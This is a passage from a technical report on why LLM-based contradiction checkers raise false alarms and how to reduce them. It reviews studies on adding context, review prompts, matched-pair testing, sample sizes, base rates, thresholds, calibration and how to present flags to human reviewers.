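Only four of the 18 combinations contradict the claim, and two support it. A checker that ignored the names and verbs and relied only on the words "safe" and "unsafe" would flag all nine combinations in the bottom half of the table, five of them wrongly, and accept all nine in the top half, seven of them wrongly.

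Two statements can be compatible even when one gives an editor reason to doubt the other. If Moe is the engineer who inspected the bridge, Moe's opinion is a good reason to doubt that it is safe. The checker should then report that the engineer disputes the claim and quote the inspection report if it can find it.

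## Giving the checker more context, and what it costs

False alarms of every kind can arise because the checker hasn't read enough of the surrounding text. For example, the year of a population figure may be in a heading, and a speaker's name may be in the previous sentence. A checker that also read those parts might avoid several kinds of false alarm, whereas a rounding instruction helps only with numbers and an alias list only with names.

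Missing information seems to make false alarms more likely. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a model that looks for conflicts when new documents enter a database. On pairs from FEVER, a large collection of claims with Wikipedia evidence, the model flagged 30.7% of the pairs in which the evidence neither supported nor refuted the claim, but only 11.3% of those in which the evidence supported it.

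### Reading the sentences around a claim

The best evidence that context helps comes from *CLASH*, a system that Abdullah As Sami and colleagues at the University of South Florida built to find contradictions between policies. They tested it on 100 policy documents from a local government and 43 regulations and policies from their university.

The first stage is permissive. The government collection has 1,755 clauses of about a sentence each, or more than 1.5 million possible pairs. A language model writes a short note on what each clause does and whom it covers, and a search program uses the notes to find related clauses. The model also writes a sentence that would contradict each clause, and the program ranks clauses that resemble this sentence higher. GPT-5 mini then screens the remaining 31,000 or so pairs and is told to keep any that might conflict. It kept 490 government pairs, including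 92 of the 100 known contradictions, and 844 university pairs, including all 50 known ones.

In the second stage, another model judges one pair at a time. It reads each clause with the five clauses before it and the five after it, and a marker shows which clause to judge. For comparison, the researchers also gave the models the same pairs without the surrounding text.

| Model | Government: contradictions found | Government: false alarms | University: contradictions found | University: false alarms |
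|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81 → 76 | 29 → 5 | 43 → 43 | 29 → 6 |
| Mistral Large | 77 → 71 | 48 → 19 | 40 → 40 | 37 → 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74 → 69 | 31 → 14 | 40 → 41 | 46 → 44 |
| Phi-4 | 92 → 65 | 214 → 9 | 50 → 32 | 506 → 13 |

With context, GPT-5.1's precision rose from 74% to 94% on the government policies and from 60% to 88% on the university's. Without context, Phi-4, a much smaller model, confirmed every pair as a contradiction. With context, it rejected nearly all the false alarms but also many real contradictions. Context hardly improved Llama 4 Maverick's results on the university policies.

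Most of the false alarms that context prevented involved exceptions or scope. Suppose one policy requires two weeks' notice for leave, and another allows staff to request sick leave on the same day. The two rules seem to conflict until the checker reads the next sentence of the first policy, which exempts sick leave. Scope matters at the university because it has parallel rules for faculty and other staff. Pairs that mixed the two groups made up 19.8% of the candidates after the first stage, but almost none of the false alarms that remained after the second.

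The same reasoning can lead a model to dismiss a real contradiction. GPT-5.1 missed 24 contradictions in the government policies. The first stage had lost eight of them, and the model rejected the other 16. It also rejected all seven that it missed in the university policies. In most of these rejections, it wrongly concluded that the two clauses applied to different situations.

These results may not carry over fully to ordinary text, because the researchers wrote the contradictions themselves and inserted them into real policies. A planted clause has no exception written for it nearby, so the surrounding text may be less likely to resolve the contradiction than in a real document. The false-alarm counts also leave out flags that paired a planted clause with the wrong passage. The researchers didn't test rounded figures, translated names or reported beliefs.

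The system also found five contradictions that were already in real policies, three at the university and two in US federal personnel rules. Four models voted on the candidates, and the researchers checked the shortlist by hand. In one of the five, two university policies require different forms for reporting discrimination, the "Equal Opportunity Report Form" and the "Equal Opportunity Compliance Inquiry Form". These would be the same form if the university had renamed it and updated only one policy. The surrounding sentences may not show whether that happened, and a checker would need a list of forms to find out.

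### How much text to add

The researchers also varied the number of clauses on each side for two of the models. Each cell shows contradictions found, then false alarms, calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Clauses on each side | Mistral Large, government | Llama 4 Maverick, government | Mistral Large, university | Llama 4 Maverick, university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 / 16 | 76 / 25 | 40 / 9 | 40 / 66 |
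| 3 | 69 / 14 | 75 / 24 | 41 / 11 | 42 / 47 |
| 5 | 71 / 19 | 69 / 14 | 40 / 11 | 41 / 44 |
| 7 | 66 / 18 | 68 / 16 | 41 / 9 | 40 / 34 |
| 10 | 72 / 20 | 62 / 17 | 37 / 9 | 39 / 15 |

No window size was best everywhere. Mistral Large got most of the benefit from a single clause on each side. Llama 4 Maverick's poor result on the university policies was partly due to the window size. It raised 46 false alarms with no context, 66 with one clause on each side, and 15 with ten. On the government policies, however, the same model with the widest window missed 14 of the contradictions it had found with the narrowest. A team should therefore test a few sizes on its own documents and with its own model.

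Giving the model a whole document and asking it to find every contradiction worked much worse. Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick found over 90% of the contradictions within single documents this way, but they raised seven to eight false alarms for each real one. The models had plenty of context, but they also had to search every possible pair of clauses at once.

Extra text can cause false alarms if the model treats it as more material to check. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, recall was similar whether a new passage held one claim (85.3%) or several (84.3%). But precision fell from 92.1% to 81.9% with the longer passages, because the model flagged more of the harmless ones. The prompt in *CLASH* may avoid some of these false alarms by marking the clause under review in each passage. A checker that adds context should do the same, although neither study tested the marker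 separately.

### Tools, debates and longer instructions

More elaborate designs didn't improve on one model reading a fixed amount of text. In *CLASH*, this simpler design had a best F1 of 84% on the government policies and 87% on the university policies. An agent that could search for more evidence reached 69% and 73%. Three other designs scored between 62% and 69% on both collections. One used a specialist model for each type of contradiction, another had several models debate each pair, and the third let a model call tools repeatedly.

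A design that rechecked only the pairs the first model was unsure about scored 84% on the government policies, matching the single reading, but only 67% on the university's. The researchers think rechecking could still be useful when some cases need a closer look.

They give three reasons for these results. The evidence for each pair already fitted in one prompt, so searching mostly added noise. Some of the extra material gave the model unrelated grounds for explaining away a real conflict. And every additional call to a model can fail, for example if the model invents the name of a tool or returns an answer that the program can't read. The published comparison has only F1 scores for these designs, so it doesn't show whether they raised more false alarms or missed more contradictions, although explaining away real conflicts would lead to missed contradictions.

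The researchers also tried longer instructions. They wrote a block of 20 to 25 lines for each of three groups of contradictions: conflicting values, conflicting permissions, and conflicting authority or procedures. Each block listed patterns to accept and patterns to reject. The system added the block that matched the type of contradiction suspected in the first stage.

On the government policies, the blocks raised the recall of Llama 3.2, a very small model, from 6% to 68%, and that of Qwen 2.5 from 57% to 81%. But precision fell in all ten combinations of model and collection. Phi-4's false alarms on the university policies rose from 13 to 62, and GPT-5.1's from 6 to 15, although GPT-5.1 found no more contradictions than before. (These counts come from the published precision and recall.)

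Adding a page of rules about rounding, names, dates and beliefs to a prompt may make a checker less precise. The blocks in this test, which included patterns to reject, made false alarms more common, possibly because a detailed description of a numerical conflict makes the model more likely to report one. Rules that describe only acceptable differences might work better, but a team should measure both precision and recall before adopting them.

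### When the evidence still has to be found

CLAIRE benefited from its two extra tools, "clarify" for namesakes and "explain" for unfamiliar terms. Semnani and colleagues tested the agent with neither tool, with one and with both, using GPT-4o on the validation set, and report the highest F1 with both.

The "clarify" tool summarizes ten retrieved passages, and its instructions cover events with the same name in different years, such as the Olympics. The "explain" tool relies on what the model learned in training, so it can repeat outdated information. CLAIRE's prompt lets the model use either tool's output to clear up ambiguities, but not to support or contradict the claim. This rule is sensible because it stops the model from treating its own summary as evidence.

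The F1 scores alone don't show whether the tools reduced false alarms. The results for reranking, in which a language model puts the most relevant search results first, provide more detail. The last two columns are estimates from the published accuracy and F1.

| System | AUROC | Contradictions found (of 135) | False alarms (of 342 consistent facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIRE | 78.1% → 80.9% | 112 → 116 | 98 → 93 |
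| Retrieve-and-verify | 76.5% → 78.5% | 113 → 118 | 112 → 109 |

Reranking improved CLAIRE's AUROC by 2.8 percentage points, but prevented only about five of 98 false alarms. Retrieving more passages or allowing more steps changed the results by less than 3%. These figures come from single runs, so chance could account for some of the gains.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because their checkers start with different information. In *CLASH*, the first stage has already found both clauses, and the surrounding documents usually contain what the model needs to judge the pair. CLAIRE starts with one fact and has to find its evidence somewhere in Wikipedia. In the Jonathan Browning case, the sentences around the claim name his half-brothers, but the checker can learn only by searching that the gunsmith born in 1805 was their father.

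The comparisons also differ, since Semnani and colleagues removed tools from an agent that depended on searching, while As Sami and colleagues added tools to a model that already had its evidence. Even CLAIRE had only a small advantage over retrieve-and-verify.

Together, the results suggest searching first, then adding a fixed amount of text around both the claim and each relevant passage. The checker would call another tool only to settle a specific question, such as which of two people a name refers to. Nobody has tested this combination on the false alarms described here.

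### Checking the flags a second time

Having the model review its own flags takes less computation. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, compared several ways of doing this. They used 449 documents with a planted contradiction and 442 without one, averaging about 38 sentences each.

In one method, the model received only the sentences it had flagged and chose which ones were really inconsistent. If it chose none, the document passed. In another, the model received its earlier answer together with the whole document and could revise the answer if it wasn't very confident. The table also includes results for a majority vote over several runs. Each cell shows the share of consistent documents flagged, followed by the share of contradictory documents caught.

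| Method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no review | 39.9% / 76.3% | 25.4% / 61.6% |
| Review of the flagged sentences only | 35.6% / 71.2% | 23.5% / 58.3% |
| Majority vote | 29.7% / 78.7% | 33.9% / 61.2% |
| Review with the whole document | 14.4% / 67.0% | 11.9% / 26.7% |

Reviewing the flagged sentences on their own barely reduced false alarms, probably because sentences that seem contradictory out of context still seem contradictory on a second reading. With the whole document, GPT-4o's false-alarm rate fell by almost two thirds, but its recall also fell by about nine points. Llama also raised fewer false alarms, but it missed nearly three quarters of the contradictions.

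The two review prompts also had different instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context. But the result fits the policy study, where the surrounding text prevented many false alarms but weaker models missed more real contradictions. In the FINAL tests, deciding first whether a summary had any error similarly raised precision and lowered recall.

Voting helped GPT-4o on both measures but made Llama's false alarms more common. A vote can cancel out random mistakes, but not a mistake that the model makes in most runs. If a model consistently treats "5 million" as an exact figure, the vote will still reject 4.8 million.

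### Arguing both sides

Another way to discourage a hasty verdict is to ask for reasons against it. For every fact, WikiCollide's annotators saw reasons why it was inconsistent with the evidence and reasons why it was consistent, which GPT-4o generated in separate calls.

Semnani and colleagues didn't measure whether these arguments made the labels more accurate. They also didn't use them in CLAIRE's own verdicts, so their results can't show whether this approach reduces false alarms.

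Other systems give the arguments to a model instead of a person. *Retrieval Augmented Fact Verification by Synthesizing Contrastive Arguments* (2024) describes a checker that writes a supporting and a refuting argument from the retrieved documents, then reaches a verdict using worked examples. *ART* (2026) divides the work between a supporter, an attacker and a judge. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), two agents with different search tools debate a claim, and if they still disagree after the last round, a judge decides. Like CLAIRE, these agents have to find their own evidence, so their task differs from judging two policy clauses that are already side by side.

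The effect of more context on people is better known. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers judge difficult claims. They were right 59% of the time with no help, 73% with retrieved Wikipedia passages, and 74% with an explanation from ChatGPT. People shown arguments for both sides were less likely to follow ChatGPT when it was wrong, but were no more accurate than people who had only the passages.

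One of the study's examples shows how this method can create a false alarm. The claim, which is true, is that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. When asked to argue that the claim was false, ChatGPT objected that Neptune has 14 known moons, which it said contradicted "more than 13". It also counted proposals for future missions as visits. ChatGPT was much weaker in 2023, but any model that must argue for a contradiction may invent one. If a team uses this method, the final prompt should allow the model to reject the refuting argument completely.

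### Isolating the claims that conflict

Some systems remove contradictory claims, for example before a model uses a set of search results to write an answer, so a false alarm deletes a true statement. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles*, found that models often delete far more than necessary when they detect a conflict. Their system, QXR, is designed to keep as many claims as possible.

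Comparing claims in pairs can miss contradictions. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara play in a match between two teams, and a report describes each pair of them as opponents. Any two of those three claims can be true together, but all three can't.

QXR first uses a language model to check whether the whole set of claims is consistent. If not, it splits the set and checks smaller groups until it finds a minimal conflict, a group that becomes consistent if any one claim is removed. It removes a claim from that group and checks the remaining claims again, repeating until the model finds no conflict. If it has found several conflicts, it gives priority to removing a claim they share.

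This takes more calls than a single prompt but far fewer than checking every pair. Thirty claims form 435 pairs, and finding the one pair that conflicts takes at least nine yes-or-no answers in the worst case. The number of calls QXR needs grows with the size of each conflict and only slowly with the size of the set.

He et al. tested QXR on groups of about 30 claims with planted contradictions, drawn from VitaminC and FEVER. In the simpler method, they prompted the model once to return the largest consistent set of claims. The table shows the share of compatible claims that each method wrongly removed, calculated from the published recall.

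| Model | VitaminC: one prompt → QXR | FEVER: one prompt → QXR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.3% → 4.3% | 9.9% → 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.6% → 3.2% | 1.6% → 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.0% → 1.0% | 17.9% → 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.4% → 0.5% | 2.5% → 2.0% |

QXR's gains were largest on VitaminC, where claims often differ by one small detail. On FEVER, Claude Opus 4.6 did better with the single prompt. Its poor single-prompt result on VitaminC may also exaggerate QXR's advantage. Only 65% of the claims it kept there belonged in the consistent set, compared with over 95% for the other models, so the single prompt may have failed completely on some groups.

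Keeping more claims can also mean keeping more real conflicts. On RAMDocs, a set of questions with conflicting search results, QXR reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrongful removals from 18.6% to 14.6%. But the share of kept claims that should have been kept dropped from 96.2% to 88.7%, so overall F1 fell slightly.

QXR limits the damage from a conflict, but it doesn't check whether the conflict is real. If the model labels 4.8 million and 5 million as contradictory, QXR will isolate the two figures and remove one. He et al. warn that apparent inconsistencies may reflect legitimate disagreement or different levels of detail, and that automatic removal could suppress valid or minority evidence.

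A safer system would first identify how two claims differ. The system that Wei and colleagues built to compare Wikipedia with Wikidata does this, because each kind of difference needs a different response. If one source is merely more precise, an editor can add the missing detail to the other, but if the values are incompatible, someone has to check the context and the date. QXR could keep both claims in the first case and act only in the second. Nobody has tested the two systems together.

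### Which remedy suits which false alarm

None of these studies counts false alarms separately for rounding, names, dates and beliefs. The second column of the table below contains measured results, and the other four columns contain inferences from how each remedy works.

| Remedy | Measured | Numbers | Names | Dates | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text around each claim | Fewer false alarms for all four models in *CLASH*, usually with the same or lower recall | If it gives a unit or definition | If it gives both names | Likely | Likely |
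| Tools that clarify names and explain terms | Highest F1 for CLAIRE with both; effect on false alarms unknown | If a term needs explaining | Likely for namesakes, less so for aliases | For recurring events | Unlikely |
| Reranking | About five fewer false alarms out of 98 for CLAIRE | Slight | Slight | Slight | Slight |
| Review with the whole document | False alarms fell from 39.9% to 14.4% with GPT-4o; recall also fell | If it gives a unit or definition | If it gives both names | Likely | Likely |
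| Instructions for each type of contradiction | Lower precision in all ten tests | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Arguments for both sides | Effect on labels not measured in WikiCollide | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Possible |
| QXR | Fewer claims wrongly removed in most tests | Limits the damage only | Limits the damage only | Limits the damage only | Limits the damage only |
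| Rounding rule | No comparison with and without it | Likely | No | No | No |
| Alias list | 145 of 150 changed verdicts were right when grading answers to questions | No | Likely | No | No |

Adding the surrounding text is the best first remedy for missing dates and speakers, because it often contains what the extracted claim left out. Rounded figures and translated names will usually still need their own rules, because more text doesn't change how a model compares two numbers and may not include the other version of the name.

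## Measuring false alarms and deciding what a person should see

A team can test its checker on a few hundred pairs to measure how often it raises false alarms about numbers, names, dates and beliefs. The team can then use the results to decide which flags an editor should review.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair has one claim and two pieces of evidence that look alike but need opposite verdicts.

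| Kind | Claim | Compatible evidence | Contradictory evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | The country has 4.8 million people | It has 5 million people | It has 5.0 million people |
| Names | The band's first album was "DoriMusu 1" | Its first album was "Dreams 1" | Its first album was "Dreams 2" |
| Dates | Norhaven had 18,300 residents in 2011 | It had 16,900 residents in 2021 | It had 16,900 residents in 2011 |
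| Beliefs | Lund believes the bridge is safe | Moe believes it is unsafe | Lund believes it is unsafe |

The two pieces of evidence in each pair differ in only one detail, so a checker that ignores it gives both the same verdict and gets one wrong. The false-alarm rate is the share of compatible evidence that the checker flags, and pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gets both verdicts right. A checker that accepts everything would score 50% on plain accuracy but zero on both recall and pair accuracy.

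Real models can come close to this. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, on ordinary claims about numbers. The model accepted 96% of the true claims in which they had harmlessly reworded the number, but it caught only 9% of the claims they had made false by changing or hiding the number.

Aarnes and Setty (2025) ran an earlier test, in *NumPert*, that is closer to the rounding problem. They made two new versions of 170 true claims, one acceptable and one false. For example, "1,025 dollars" became "about 1000 dollars" in the acceptable version and "about 1200 dollars" in the false one. They also tried a prompt with worked examples of altered numbers.

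| Model | Original true claims rejected | Rounded claims rejected | False versions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24% | 25% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15% | 19% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 39% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with examples | 18% | 40% | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16% | 26% | 78% |
| Qwen3 32B, with examples | 21% | 41% | 89% |

In this table, GPT-5 rejected a quarter of the rounded claims, but it rejected almost as many of the originals, so rounding caused few of those rejections. For Gemini, rounding more than doubled the rejections. A test set should therefore also include each claim with evidence that matches it exactly, to show how many rejections are due to rounding. The examples in the prompt helped Qwen3 catch more false versions but also made it reject far more of the acceptable ones.

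Training can improve both the false alarm rate and the share of false claims caught. In the 2026 study, a version of Qwen3 8B trained on altered claims rejected only 2% of the acceptable claims with "about" and caught 94% of the false ones. GPT-5.4 Pro, without this training, rejected 23% and caught 93%. But when Aarnes and Setty left the "about" examples out of the training data, Qwen3 8B rejected 46% of the acceptable claims, so learning to accept one kind of harmless difference doesn't guarantee that a model will accept another.

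They also tested models on 5,227 pairs from VitaminC in which a Wikipedia edit had changed a number in the evidence. A model trained only on altered claims got 78% of the verdicts right, but it got both verdicts right in only 54% of the pairs. For example, it accepted "$24.9 million" as support for a claim that a film had earned more than $25 million. Training on changes to both claims and evidence raised the share of pairs with both verdicts right to 97%.

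Wikipedia's edit history is a good source of naturally occurring contradictions. *MOLDCAST* (2026) uses it to build almost 2,000 test pairs, with paraphrases made by translating sentences into German and back. A filter discards any paraphrase that changes a number or a capitalised word. This keeps the labels reliable but also removes rounded figures and translated names, so a team has to write those examples itself.

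### One score for each kind

A low overall rate of false alarms can hide a much higher rate for one kind of complaint. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gave AI reviewers clean copies of scientific papers and had a panel judge the reviewers' complaints. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints were clearly false. But when the leading systems complained about mathematics, 30% of their complaints were false for astrophysics papers and 67% for machine-learning papers. Half of all the false complaints were about mathematics.

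That study's "false-positive rate" is the share of flags that are false, not the share of sound statements that a system flags. The two can move in opposite directions. With a more structured prompt, GPT-5.5's false flags on the machine-learning papers fell from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the published rate rose from 9% to 13%. Comparing two checkers therefore requires knowing what each rate is a share of.

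A false-alarm rate also depends on the prompt and the date of the test. In *HALLMARK*, rewording the prompt changed a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7% of genuine references in May 2026 and 15% in September. *HALLMARK* attributes the increase to changes in the online service. A team that uses a model through an online service should rerun the test every few months.

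### How many pairs a test needs

The usual formula for estimating a rate is

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / E²

where *n* is the number of examples, *p* is the expected rate and *E* is the margin of error. The value of *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.576 for 99%. If nobody knows what rate to expect, *p* = 0.5 is the safe choice because it gives the largest *n*. Semnani and colleagues wanted 99% confidence and a margin of 5 percentage points for their audit of Wikipedia, which requires 664 facts, and they checked 700.

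For a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence, a team needs 385 pairs of each of the four kinds, or 1,540 in all. A margin of 10 points reduces this to 97 of each kind, or 388 in all, which is enough to show whether translated names cause far more false alarms than rounding. Each pair contributes to both the false-alarm rate and recall.

The examples have to be independent. Ten pairs about one country's population provide little more information than one, and running the same pair three times doesn't triple the sample. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,551 judgments from five models on only 19 tasks, so its statistical analysis grouped the judgments by task.

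A margin of 5 points is too wide for a checker that rarely raises false alarms. If it raises none on *n* sound claims, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or about 3% for 100 claims.

Comparing two prompts takes fewer examples if both run on the same pairs, because only the verdicts that change matter. Suppose a new prompt corrects 12 of the old prompt's verdicts but gets 3 wrong that the old one got right. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3.5% of the time, so the improvement is probably real.

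### Why precision falls on ordinary text

Half of the comparisons in a set of matched pairs are contradictions, but in ordinary text contradictions are rare. Bayes' rule shows how this base rate affects precision:

precision = *r* × *b* / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Here *r* is recall, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *b* is the share of claims that are contradictory. Suppose a checker catches 70% of contradictions and clears 70% of sound claims. The table shows its results on 1,000 claims, first with *b* set to the share of contradictions in WikiCollide's test set and then with *b* set to the lower-bound estimate for Wikipedia.

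| | 41% contradictory | 3.3% contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 410 | 33 |
| Contradictions flagged | 287 | 23 |
| Sound claims | 590 | 967 |
| Sound claims flagged | 177 | 290 |
| Precision | 62% | 7% |

The checker is equally good in both cases, but an editor using it on ordinary articles would find about 13 false alarms for every real contradiction. F1 falls too, from 66% to 13%.

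For a given base rate, precision depends only on the ratio of recall to the false-alarm rate. If 3.3% of claims are contradictory, recall must be about 29 times the false-alarm rate for half the flags to be correct. A checker with 70% recall could therefore wrongly flag at most 2.4% of sound claims.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tested one detector on three datasets. Its precision averaged about 95% on the two where most cases were real, but was 18% on the third, where only 10.5% were real, close to the 17.7% that Bayes' rule predicted. In *HALLMARK*, if 2% of references were fabricated, one in every six to ten flags from the best independent tools would point to a fabricated reference, compared with fewer than one in 35 from the most aggressive.

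This calculation assumes that the false-alarm rate stays the same, but it may not. CLAIRE's results on the WikiCollide test set imply a precision of about 6% on ordinary Wikipedia text, but its precision in the random audit was about 52%. The two figures differ because the sound facts in WikiCollide are unusually hard.

A published precision or F1 score is therefore a poor guide to how a checker will perform on other text. Recall and the false-alarm rate are better guides, but only if the test claims resemble the text the checker will read. The surest way to measure its performance is to run the checker on several hundred random claims from that text and check every flag by hand.

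### Setting a threshold from costs

A higher threshold makes a checker flag less, but it doesn't make it any better at telling real contradictions from harmless differences. Signal detection theory, which Chen and colleagues apply to LLM reviewers, measures the tendency to flag separately from the ability to tell the two apart. The measure of that ability is *d′*, the difference between recall and the false-alarm rate after converting each to a position on a normal curve. On WikiCollide's validation set, CLAIRE flagged less with o3-mini than with GPT-4o and raised half as many false alarms. But it was also worse at telling contradictions from harmless differences, with a *d′* of about 1.1 with o3-mini and 1.7 with GPT-4o.

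The right threshold depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a wasted review. If a wasted review does harm *w* and a missed error does harm *m*, the checker should flag a claim when the probability of a contradiction is above *w*/(*w* + *m*). An editor who considers a missed error as bad as two wasted reviews should see claims with a probability above 33%. If a missed error is as bad as 50 wasted reviews, the threshold drops to 2%.

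A team without reliable probabilities can instead compare the total harm from wasted reviews and missed errors. The figures below are invented and cover 1,000 claims, 33 of them contradictory. The last three columns give the total harm, measured in wasted reviews, under three assumptions about how bad a missed error is.

| Threshold | Missed errors | False alarms | A miss costs 2 reviews | A miss costs 10 | A miss costs 50 |
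|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 193 | 199 | 223 | **343** |
| Middle | 10 | 48 | 68 | **148** | 548 |
| High | 20 | 10 | **50** | 210 | 1,010 |

Each threshold is best under one of the three views. The low threshold also requires enough reviewers, because its 193 false alarms would take about 21 hours to review at 6.5 minutes each, the average in WikiCollide.

#### Scores that don't mean what they seem to

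The probability formula works only if scores are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of claims scored 0.7 are real contradictions. LLM scores are often not calibrated. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had a model state the probability that one answer was better than another. When the model gave probabilities between 60% and 80%, they averaged 69%, but it was right 46% of the time. When it gave probabilities between 80% and 100%, they averaged 88%, and it was right 76% of the time.

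A team can make the same comparison by grouping claims by their checker score and counting the real contradictions in each group. The claims have to come from ordinary text, because a claim that scores 0.7 is usually more likely to be a real contradiction in a test set where 41% of claims are contradictory than on a typical page.

Some models also give few intermediate scores where a threshold could be set. In CLAIRE, o3-mini scored most claims near 0 or 1. Having too few distinct scores is a common problem. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) tested nine models on three sets of yes-or-no questions. The models' stated confidence usually ranked their answers well, but took only 1 to 13 distinct values. On one test, GPT-4o mini used just two, so an operator could choose between only two settings.

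Recalibration can't fix this, because it only relabels the existing values. Asking ten narrower questions about each case and combining the answers statistically produced as many as 282 different values. But this takes ten calls to the model, and it sometimes made a good ranking much worse. For GPT-4.1 mini on medical questions, a ranking score with a maximum of 1 fell from 0.95 to 0.67. Asking the original question in ten different wordings usually preserved the ranking better.

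A confidence threshold cannot remove mistakes that the model makes confidently. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a panel of LLM judges sometimes chose "supported" or "refuted" when the evidence justified neither. The panel's average confidence was 90% for 28 of these errors and 93% for correct verdicts, so any threshold that removed most of the errors would also have removed many correct verdicts. A false alarm over an undated population figure is the same kind of mistake, since the right answer is "not enough information", and the remedy is to restore the date.

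### What false alarms do to the people who check them

CLAIRE's user study is the most direct evidence about editors. Semnani and colleagues recruited eight Wikipedia editors with a median of about 2,100 edits. Each editor spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE's browser extension and no outside searches, and 30 minutes on a different article with any other tools they liked. The order of the two sessions was random.

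The editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight felt more confident about finding them. One said that, without CLAIRE, finding articles with overlapping information was among the harder parts of the work. But false alarms were among the editors' main complaints. The editor who was annoyed by each wrong flag accepted that highlighting doubtful claims might be better in theory.

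Eight people are too few for a precise estimate, and a half-hour session can't show whether editors would still read the flags after a month of false alarms.

*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) observed 22 people checking news articles based on data, with a tool that suggested claims to examine. They judged the claim correct in 71% of their 133 verdicts and misleading in 17%. They rated the automatic check 5.6 out of 7, but named it as the most helpful tool for only 23% of verdicts. The study warns that checking every claim may add to readers' workload.

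Studies of other warning systems give mixed results on whether false alarms do more harm than misses. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reviews these studies and reports that false alarms often damaged trust and performance more. But most of those studies used difficult detection tasks, and one that compared easy misses with easy false alarms found similar effects on trust. In another, a system that missed a fault and highlighted a sound area at the same time did more harm than the sum of the two mistakes made separately. A fact checker makes both mistakes at once when it flags a harmless rounding and overlooks a wrong date in the same sentence.

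### What to show a reviewer

The simplest way to limit the workload is to show only the most suspicious claims. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on reviews of scientific papers, where 4.8% of comments misstated something about the paper. The system splits each comment into explicit statements and checks each one against the paper. Among the 5% of comments it ranked as most suspicious, errors were two to three times as common as in a random selection, but still only about 10% to 14% of these flags were right.

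They also simulated an editor who reads the three most suspicious comments on each paper. This editor would find an error in 40% of the papers that had one when the system checked all the comments in a review together, compared with 29% when GPT-5.5 judged whole comments. The two methods had similar AUROC scores. AUROC covers the whole list, so a team that shows people only the top should measure how many errors appear there.

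Each of these flags includes the exact statement that the paper seems to refute, so a person can check it without rereading the paper. For example, one reviewer complained that a paper lacked a summary of its takeaways, and the system gave this statement a probability of 4%. The authors had replied that every experiment section ended with a summary.

The reviewer also needs to see the original sentence. In a sample of failures, Song and colleagues traced 58% of the false alarms on language-processing papers to the splitting step, which had added to the comment, made it vaguer or changed its target. A person who sees both versions on the screen can spot these changes at once, and could also spot a population figure that is missing its year.

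For the four kinds of difference in the matched pairs, a flag could also name the most likely harmless explanation.

| Kind | Details to show with the two passages | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | The quantity, the unit and the range that each figure covers | Rounding, or different definitions |
| Names | The database entry and the name in the original language | Two names for one thing |
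| Dates | The period each statement covers, and where the date came from | The value changed |
| Beliefs | Who holds the view, and the verb | The texts report different people's views |

A flag might then read: "Possible conflict. The article gives a population of 5.0 million and the census table gives 4.8 million, both for 2020. Rounding can't explain the difference, but the table may leave out overseas territories." An editor reading this would know what to look up. Nobody has tested whether such explanations save time. They should be short and specific, because the crowdworkers who read ChatGPT's arguments for both sides were no more accurate than those who had only the evidence.

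Each flag's wording should acknowledge that the checker may be wrong. *HALLMARK* points out that flagging a reference amounts to accusing a named author, and recommends treating each flag as a prompt for human review, not as a finding. Flags that rest on the same assumption should appear together. If CLAIRE had grouped the flags based on the false assumption that Palladian architecture is incompatible with other styles, an editor could have dismissed them all at once.

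Some teams will have a second model review the flags first, and it needs clear labels too. Chen and colleagues asked five models to approve or reject restaurant recommendations, using customer reviews as evidence. When the reviews didn't name the restaurant, about 60% of the wrong rejections cited this as a reason. Adding the name eliminated that reason and sharply reduced wrong rejections. Wrong rejections increased when the models saw detailed accounts of how the recommender had checked its work. The rate rose from 58% to 96% in the most susceptible model but barely changed in the two Claude models. A second model should therefore see the labelled evidence, but probably not the first model's long explanation.

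CLAIRE's extension lets editors mark each flag as right or wrong, which several of them liked. If editors also recorded the reason, such as "rounded" or "different year", every rejected flag could become the harmless half of a new matched pair. This feedback can't be used to find missed contradictions, because editors respond only to what the checker flags. To estimate recall, someone also has to check a random sample of the claims the checker passed.
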